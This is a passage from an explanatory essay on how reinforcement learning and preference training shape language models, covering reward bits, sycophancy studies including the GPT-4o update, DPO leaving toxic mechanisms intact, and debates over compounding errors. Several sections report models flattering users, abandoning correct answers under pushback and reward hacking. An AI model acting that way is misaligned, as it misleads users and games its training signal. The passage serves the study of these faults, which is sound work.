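which is 1 bit if p is 50%, 0.14 bits if p is 2%, and practically zero if success is one in a trillion. An answer may run to thousands of tokens, and the verdict gives no indication of which ones were responsible. A correct solution that contains a useless detour has the detour reinforced along with everything else.

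R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, which makes about 5.3 million verdicts on correctness. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so the total is at most 5.3 million bits, or around 670 kilobytes. Pretraining had supplied 14.8 trillion tokens, which is nearly three million times as much information even at an assumed one bit per token. The RLHF Book likewise says that reinforcement learning teaches a model only "a few bits", and notes that it seems to have worked for reasoning only on strong models from about 2024 onwards.

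The 670 kilobytes figure is not a ceiling on ability, since each of AlphaZero's games against itself also provided only about one bit. Most of what pretraining teaches concerns wording and facts, while each verdict concerns the ability the developer wants to improve. Learning this way takes a lot of computation because the model has to produce a whole answer to get each bit, but it can keep getting more.

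Many developers raise the rate by discarding problems that the starting model solves less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. By the formula above, each verdict then initially carries at least 0.72 bits. This filter also keeps training near the limit of what the model can do. Another option is to reward individual steps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer improved accuracy and reduced reward hacking, but they could do this because their word problems came with a complete map of the correct steps.

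Using more computation has had mixed results in these studies. R1-Zero's accuracy improved greatly during training, and Du and colleagues' small model began to reason better only after a long training run. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, longer training kept raising accuracy on single attempts but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. More training of the same kind therefore improves a model's reliability more consistently than it widens the range of problems the model can solve. Moving on to harder problems as the model improves looks like a better way to widen that range.

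Training also requires more work as tasks get longer. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and that R1 therefore improved little in that area over the company's earlier model. If producing and checking each answer took an hour, a run the size of R1-Zero's would require over five million hours of work, though many attempts could run at once.

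### Tasks that nothing can check

Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively. They are much less hopeful about tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build. DeepSeek used supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning for those tasks.

Training on checkable tasks might also improve a model's performance on other tasks. The RLHF Book says that improvements carry over to some fields outside the training problems, but for R1 the effect was uneven. The reasoning stage raised its AIME accuracy by 15 points and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by nearly 10. Its score on ArenaHard, where a judge compares open-ended answers, fell by about 4.

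*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the substitutes that researchers have tried where no exact check exists. One is a rubric, which breaks quality into separate criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. For a letter turning down a job offer, the criteria might be that it refuses clearly and doesn't invent a reason. Each is easier to judge than whether the letter is good. But a letter can meet every criterion and still be cold or far too long, and training against the rubric doesn't penalize either fault. Yang and colleagues count rubric scores as proxies for what the developer wants, as reward models are. The limits on human and AI judges therefore apply to rubrics too, though perhaps less severely.

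Another substitute rewards answers that agree with the model's other answers. Suppose 9 of 16 attempts at a problem give the answer 12, and 4 give 15. Training on agreement will make 12 more common, even if the correct answer is 15. This can make the model more consistent on problems it usually gets right, but it makes the model worse on problems it usually gets wrong.

Real-world results are a better guide when they are available. If a model books a flight, software can confirm that the booking exists. Despite his doubts about reinforcement learning, Karpathy sees promise in environments where a model acts and observes the consequences. He thinks the main difficulty is building enough varied, well-made ones. Yang and colleagues note that such environments can also contain errors, which a model may learn to exploit.

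The gap in coverage is a problem for the weak path view, which depends on rewards continuing to improve. It doesn't support the detour view, because a system with a different architecture would also need a way to tell whether its poem or business plan was good. For some of the most valuable tasks, reliable checks exist but are very slow. A clinical trial can establish whether a new drug works, but it takes years, so running 16 trials for every question in a training batch isn't feasible.

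## Faults that preference training creates, and faults it covers

Developers still rely on people's preferences for tasks that can't be checked automatically, and people tend to like being agreed with. A model trained on those preferences may learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear whether or not it is true. If preference training creates this habit, the cause is the reward, and a better reward should remove it. Preference training can also hide a fault the model already had, such as a tendency to produce insults learned from web text. Hidden faults matter more to the detour view than faults created by preference training.

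### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

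All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in a public set of Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model using those features correctly predicted the labellers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although labellers also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

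Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures apply to unusually polished endorsements, each the best of 4,096 attempts.

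### How a small bias grows

Preference training can enlarge a bias as small as six points. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They start from the closed-form solution, which reweights each answer by exp(r/β). A behaviour therefore becomes more common when, among the starting model's answers, those that show it have a higher average exp(r/β) than those that don't.

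Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers endorse a user's false belief, endorsement earns 0.5 more reward than correction, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.5/0.5), or 2.72, which raises its share to 54%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means labellers choose the endorsement 62% of the time. If they chose it only 56% of the time, the gap would be 0.24, and training would still raise the share to 41%, or to 59% if β were 0.2.

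The increase also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of answers endorsed the false belief, a gap of 0.5 would raise the share to 2.7% at a β of 0.5. Training therefore has much less sycophancy to amplify in a model that already gives the true answer consistently.

Average rewards can be misleading when training pushes hard. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, nine in ten endorsements score 0, and the tenth, which is brilliantly worded, scores 2. Endorsements then average 0.2, less than corrections. Light training, with β at 2, lowers their share from 30% to 28%. Heavier training, with β at 0.2, raises it to 99%, because the brilliantly worded ones dominate. As with overoptimisation, a reward that is harmless under light training can cause a lot of harm under heavy training.

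Labellers can also prefer flattery in most comparisons without producing a reward model that favours it. The reward model depends on the average log-odds of their choices, so a few strong rejections of flattery can outweigh many mild preferences for it. If labellers choose the flattering answer over the correction 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.21 and the reward model favours correction.

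Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour endorsing a user's false belief over correcting it. For each prompt containing a false belief, a model wrote 64 endorsements and 64 corrections, and public reward models scored them. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to a model's ordinary answers. As n grew, answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicted.

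### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising bad ideas and encouraging rash decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests and a trial with some users had gone well. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release.

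OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the incident how much effect the ratings had on their own. However, the changes OpenAI named concerned user feedback, memory and newer data, not the architecture.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to rate agreement with it as correct. An independent labeller may not share the belief. The conjecture might help explain why thumbs-up ratings are risky.

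### How much comes from preference training

Sharma and colleagues had noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by running three tests on three small open models after each stage of training. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated views, and the advice test measures how often it flatters or avoids challenging someone who asks for personal advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

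| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
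| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late rise, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test, came during RLVR, after preference training had finished.

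These results count against the common claim that RLHF is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out human preferences as a contributing cause. Much of the fine-tuning data for these models came from larger models that had undergone preference training. A small model could have picked up sycophancy by imitating them, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues could not trace this. They also found that the preferred answers in all three models' preference data tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

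How strongly preference data favours agreeable answers depends on who does the judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three sets of human judgements. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values. Agreement was often appropriate, because the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so human judges do not always favour flattery.

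AI judges can also introduce a bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on scores from an AI judge. They picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to reward agreement. When the judge's instructions stressed these values, the trained model showed 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than when the instructions played them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

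Some sycophancy arises without further training. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

### Attempts to correct it

As a simple correction, Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Best-of-n sampling then consistently selected less sycophantic answers than it did with the unmodified reward model, though there was still a lot of room for improvement. In a test on the hardest misconceptions, a model told to flatter wrote sets of 4,096 answers, and the unmodified reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer.

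Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents growth is

λ = β ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over endorsements and m₀ is its average over corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the first worked example, λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the reward gap. In the example with the brilliantly worded endorsements, λ is 1.04 at a β of 0.2, even though endorsements earn less on average.

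They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had already reported in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The developer also needs a detector that recognises when the user is wrong and when the answer agrees with the user, and training would tend to favour sycophantic answers that the detector misses.

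Yang, Zehr and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in three models while the models were writing. They found a direction in each model's internal numbers that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then pushed the model away from agreement. On a 100-point scale, OLMo 3's sycophancy fell from 27.2 to 16.2, with little loss of coherence. The other two models improved by 5 or 6 points, which could be chance because the test had only 20 prompts.

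*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes asking labellers what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. This might help with errors that labellers notice, but a labeller who shares the user's false belief still won't mark agreement with it as an error. The paper reports no new experiments.

### Confidence and variety

Preference training can also damage calibration. A calibrated model that gives an answer a 70% probability is right about 70% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before RLHF to 7.4 after it.

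Preference training can make a model overconfident even when labellers are honest, because it rewards correct answers rather than accurate probabilities. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and these odds are accurate. If a correct answer earns one point, A's expected reward is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. With a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.2, ideal training multiplies the odds of A by e², or 7.4, which raises its probability to 95%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

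The original uncertainty may still be recoverable. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that dividing an RLHF model's raw token scores by one constant largely restored its calibration.

Loss of variety has a similar cause, since rewarding the best answer does little to encourage others. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but gave much less varied answers to the same prompt. RLVR can also reduce variety, so this loss can occur without human judgement.

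### Bypassing what the model learned

According to the closed-form solution, training makes an unwanted answer rare but does not eliminate it. If an insulting reply starts with a 1% chance and scores three points below the alternatives, ideal training at a β of 0.5 reduces that chance to about 1 in 40,000. Finding out whether the network also keeps the mechanism that produced the insult requires examining the network's internals.

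In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. Each layer of the network contains units called neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state, which can make particular words more likely. The researchers identified patterns that promote swear words and insults, then used DPO to train the model to prefer ordinary continuations over abusive ones. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

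The patterns had hardly changed. Small shifts spread across the network had moved its internal state away from the regions that activate those neurons. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce abuse rather than removing it. Before DPO, GPT-2's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was an obscenity. After DPO it was "work", and the obscenity had dropped to third place.

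Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They set the most toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO and left the rest of the network alone. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. The remainder came from slight changes in activity across all the neurons, just over half of which reduced toxicity while the others increased it.

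Lee and colleagues therefore oversimplified where the change happens, but the newer models' weights had also barely moved. Yang, Sondej and colleagues think the KL penalty in DPO's objective probably kept the weight changes small. If they are right, how shallow the change is depends partly on a setting the developer chooses.

### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reached a similar conclusion with small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. They took a model that could count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some versions of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could answer every example correctly by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

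In cases like this, fine-tuning often left the old ability intact and added a small transformation on top, which the researchers call a wrapper. A probe could still read the old count, and removing a few weights or neurons could restore the old behaviour. Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence in models trained on simple children's stories.

The experiment made this result more likely by making a shortcut available. But fine-tuning sometimes changes more than a wrapper, as Laubrock found with negated statements. The depth of the change seems to depend on the task and on what the model already knows.

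### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that later training tends to pull a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They treat the model as a program that compresses all the text it has learned from. Under their assumptions, training on a little new data worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely related to that dataset's size. If pretraining supplied a million times as much text as fine-tuning, the fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen roughly a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

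They tested this by training two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen the largest number of positive reviews began as the most positive, but their scores fell fastest and ended lowest. The decline slowed later, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models had come close to their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

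A pull towards the starting point would explain the fast fall, but it is less clear why it would make the models with the most positive training finish below the others. The theory also ignores the order in which a model sees its data. Another experiment compared training a model back towards an earlier version of itself with training it forwards. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes only slightly, but the earlier version's answers may simply have been easier to predict. All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, so the results apply to RLHF only by analogy.

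*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to single training examples. This makes the theory more useful to developers but does not independently test the original claim.

### Reward, data or architecture

Sycophancy, lost calibration and lost variety give the detour view little support. Different labellers, judge instructions and rewards produce different amounts of sycophancy in the same kind of network, so the architecture doesn't determine the amount. The open models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, so the reward isn't the only cause, but developers can also change the examples those models imitated.

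The toxicity studies are better evidence for the detour view's first claim, that preference training covers a symptom. The training left GPT-2's mechanisms for producing abuse in place and made the model less likely to use them. The second claim, that the covered fault is architectural, doesn't follow. GPT-2 learned insults because its pretraining text contained them, and any network that learned to predict that text well would have to learn them too, whatever its architecture. Korbak's results also suggest that developers can address such faults during pretraining, where they arise, by using human feedback at that stage.

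A defender of the detour view could argue that transformers make learned behaviour hard to delete because they spread it across shared weights, so perhaps later training can only bypass it. That may be true, but the KL penalty and the small amount of fine-tuning data could also explain why so little changes, and none of these studies compared transformers with another design. Deletion isn't always desirable either, since a model that couldn't represent an insult would be useless for moderating a forum.

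A fault that preference training covers supports the detour view only if it would appear even in a transformer whose training text gave it no reason to learn the fault. Insults are unlikely to meet that condition. False statements are harder to judge, because a model trained only on true sentences could still combine them into a false one.

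## Does every extra token make a language model more likely to fail?

A model that can combine true sentences into a false one has more chances to do so in a long answer than in a short one. In March 2023, LeCun turned this worry into a formula in a Twitter thread, which a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive language models always err"), reproduces. He pictured the correct answers to a prompt as a tree in which every token picks a branch. If each token leaves the tree with probability e, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

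(1 − e)^n

With an error rate e of 1% per token, this formula gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being correct and a 1,000-token answer a chance of about 0.004%. Better training can make e smaller, but the chance still falls toward zero as answers get longer. With e at 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance, but a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.005%.

LeCun added that RLHF may reduce e, but that the model still diverges because it still produces tokens autoregressively. This is the most precise form of the detour view, because LeCun identifies the fault, attributes it to the architecture, and predicts that it will return in longer answers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that he presented the argument again at New York University in September 2025. On his slide, he stated the assumption that errors are independent and called the problem "not fixable (without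 a major redesign)".

Even if the formula is right, small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system that gets each step right with probability p keeps its success rate above s for about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 steps if p is 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step allows tasks ten times as long. Exponential decay is therefore not enough to support the detour view. The error rate e must also stop falling before models can handle tasks as long as general intelligence requires.

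### Three assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that the risk is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one.

Even if a model can't recover from an error, it matters whether the risk of error changes from token to token. The chance of staying in the tree of correct answers is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)…, where each e is the risk at that token if everything before it was fine. This product shrinks to zero only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. If the risk started at 1% and halved every 100 tokens, the chance of a correct answer would level off at about 23%, however long the answer was. A proof might behave a little like this if its opening lines settle the method and the rest is routine. But the risk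 could also rise as the text grows.

Errors may also cluster in certain answers. Suppose half of all prompts carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk per token. The average risk is still 1%, but half of all 1,000-token answers are correct, instead of the 0.004% that would be correct if every token carried a 1% risk.

Recovery can make an even bigger difference. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model, in which the text is either on track or off track and can return. If an on-track model slips with probability 0.01 at each token and an off-track model recovers with probability 0.2, the long-run chance of being on track is

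0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

After the first few dozen tokens, length has almost no effect on the chance of failure. The model makes about ten errors in 1,000 tokens and corrects nearly all of them. Without recovery, training would have to make the per-token error rate e nearly 200 times smaller to reach a 95% chance of success at that length. Miranda proposes this comparison in a post but reports no results.

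The argument also depends on what counts as leaving the tree. Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 92", then adds "no, 102". If the tree includes answers in which the model corrects itself, the 92 never left it, and e is only the risk of a mistake that the model doesn't correct. That risk could be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. If the tree excludes such answers, the formula gives the chance of a transcript with no mistakes at all, which few users need. Either way, we can't predict how often a model's final answers will be wrong by counting its mistakes and putting the rate into the formula.

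However, a model has to avoid some mistakes the first time. An agent that has emailed confidential files to the wrong customer can detect the error at the next token but can't undo it.

### A few tokens may carry most of the risk

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object mainly to the constant rate. In their account, most tokens follow easily from nearby text, and only a few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, depend on getting something distant right. They cite a measurement that puts the share of such tokens in natural text at about 9%. If an answer of n tokens contains k key tokens, their model gives

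P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the risk at a key token and e_non is the much smaller risk at an ordinary one. For a 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens, a 1% risk at each of them and no risk elsewhere, the chance of success is 40%.

That is far better than 0.004%, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with length if key tokens remain 9% of the text. A 10,000-token answer would have 900 of them and about a 0.01% chance. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore suppose that k grows more slowly than n. If k grows with the square root of n, the 10,000-token answer has about 285 key tokens and a 6% chance. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of the length, which is slower still. If k stops growing and the risk at ordinary tokens falls toward zero quickly enough, the chance levels off.

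We can't tell from the 9% figure which of these is right. In a long calculation that needs a new intermediate result on every line, k could easily be proportional to n. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a synthesis of other work, and that nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

They also argue that majority voting could not improve accuracy if errors compounded uniformly, because several samples would produce several failures. But if 20% of a model's answers are correct and the other 80% are scattered over hundreds of wrong numbers, the correct answer will usually win the vote. The success of voting is therefore compatible with LeCun's formula.

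Their more convincing evidence is that models often revise earlier statements as they write, a point they credit to the writer Gwern. If later tokens can correct earlier ones, the risk of a wrong final answer can go down as well as up.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that was easy but long. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

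The models' accuracy on individual turns also dropped as the task went on. LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, so in this case it was too optimistic.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, so length alone hardly hurt them, but they also got worse when it had errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce likely continuations, since a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

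This explanation points to the training objective at least as much as to the architecture. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed to remedy it with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on answers it wrote itself. An answer that contains an error but corrects it and reaches the right result can earn the full reward, so training can make such corrections more common. LeCun says that RLHF may reduce e, but he doesn't mention this possibility.

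Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them more likely to complete the task than to continue the pattern of errors. But the software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their reasoning at the current turn did not refer back to previous answers. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced the problem in models without this training. The Qwen3 models may therefore have learned to avoid the effect of earlier errors without learning to find and correct them.

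In another test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six when it had to answer immediately. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, could add over 100 by writing out its reasoning first. If e were fixed, those extra tokens could only have lowered R1's accuracy, but they let it complete longer sums than V3 could. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step if errors were independent.

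Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps also helped a lot, so R1's advantage doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone. Addition is also an unusually easy test of long reasoning, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Still, R1 and V3 show that an autoregressive model can become more reliable by writing more.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked for a formula that would fit better than LeCun's. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts for eight repetitive tasks. One task was to reverse a list, and another was to multiply a number by a second number and add a third, then repeat with new numbers. All three models reasoned before answering. A formula with a constant, independent risk of error fitted the results poorly.

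Their alternative starts with attention. Suppose the network's weights make it draw a little information from the wrong tokens. In a list of similar items, these small errors tend to point the same way, so they add up as the list grows. The model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

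accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table uses an invented r of 0.0001 and compares the result with a constant-risk formula that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Constant risk | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.25% |

As tasks get longer, accuracy stays almost perfect at first, then falls more steeply than it would under a constant risk of error. But the chance of success on very long tasks is still higher than LeCun's formula predicts. The new formula fitted most tasks closely, though it deviated systematically on some and failed completely on one, which Raju and Netrapalli attribute to other effects.

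This is more useful evidence for the detour view than LeCun's formula, because it traces errors to attention, a central part of the transformer, and finds them in models that had already learned to reason. But a good fit doesn't prove that the errors arise this way. A version of the formula that treats the errors as uncorrelated fit the data about as well, and Raju and Netrapalli rejected it mainly because its parameters were harder to interpret. They start from a transformer with ideal weights, which would make no errors on these tasks if it had unlimited numerical precision and enough room to write intermediate steps. In their account, errors come from slightly wrong weights, which training might improve. Changing the prompt lowered the error rate too.

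### A proof of collapse

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that long reasoning must fail even if each step is simple. The quantity in the theorem is the decision advantage ρ, the probability that the model's internal state gives to the right conclusion minus the probability it gives to the wrong one. If every step multiplies the difference between correct and incorrect lines of reasoning by at most some η below 1, then after L steps

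ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀ × η^L

where ρ₀ is the advantage at the start. With ρ₀ at 0.9 and η at 0.99, the advantage falls below 0.1 after about 219 steps.

Liao's argument depends on η being below 1, which Liao assumes but does not derive. The assumption is hard to defend for a transformer whose context still holds the whole transcript. Each step adds a token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so two transcripts that differ at token 50 still differ there when they are 5,000 tokens long. The model might fail to use the difference, and it loses the difference if the text outgrows the context, but these are claims about particular models that someone would have to test.

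The theorem also doesn't cover reasoning that uses backtracking, resets or outside signals such as test results. Liao concludes that models should work in short segments and consolidate their results between them, not that long reasoning is impossible. A coding agent that runs its tests every few minutes already does something similar, and an autoregressive transformer writes every segment.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

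In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found what looked like LeCun's exponential decline in AI agents' success rates on real tasks. The data came from METR, a research organisation that times people on software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord thought this pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that agents are not very good at recovering after failing one.

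Under the model, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated a task length of 59 minutes at 50% success. The model's prediction at 80% success was therefore 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, from about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half to still above 20% at 12 hours. Ord mistakenly gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%. The chance of success halves with every additional hour and a half, so the prediction should be 0.4%, which makes the gap between people's results and the prediction much larger. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the figures may mix people of different ability.

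In February 2026, he withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added a parameter, k, for how the risk of failure changes during a task. If T is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success at length t is

0.5^((t/T)^k)

A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. With T set at one hour, k values of 1, 0.6 and 0.37 give very different results.

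| Task length | k = 1 (constant risk) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 2.6% | 14% |

The falling risk of failure counts against LeCun's formula as a description of agents, but it doesn't prove that they recover from mistakes. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a falling risk, because the agents that get far into a long task are mostly those that had an easy one. Ord pointed this out in 2025.

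Newer models succeeded more often mainly because their risk of failure had dropped at every stage of a task, while k had hardly changed. Fewer errors or better recovery could explain that drop, though a supporter of the detour view could read it as training that lowers e and teaches no recovery. If one agent makes an error every 10 minutes and fixes nine out of ten, and another makes an error every 100 minutes and fixes none, both fail about once every 100 minutes, so their success curves would look the same.

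The data have other limits. METR (2026) cautions that its time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work on its own. A minute on this scale is therefore not a fixed number of tokens, and longer tasks are often harder. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Uncertainty is far greater at the extremes. METR's usual curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k, but the two curves' estimates of the task length agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

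Success also declines with length in the human data, so the pattern is not peculiar to transformers. The blog post *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* argues that the world models LeCun prefers have a similar problem, because an imperfect model of how the world changes will also drift from reality as it predicts further ahead.

### Inside ninety-five failed runs

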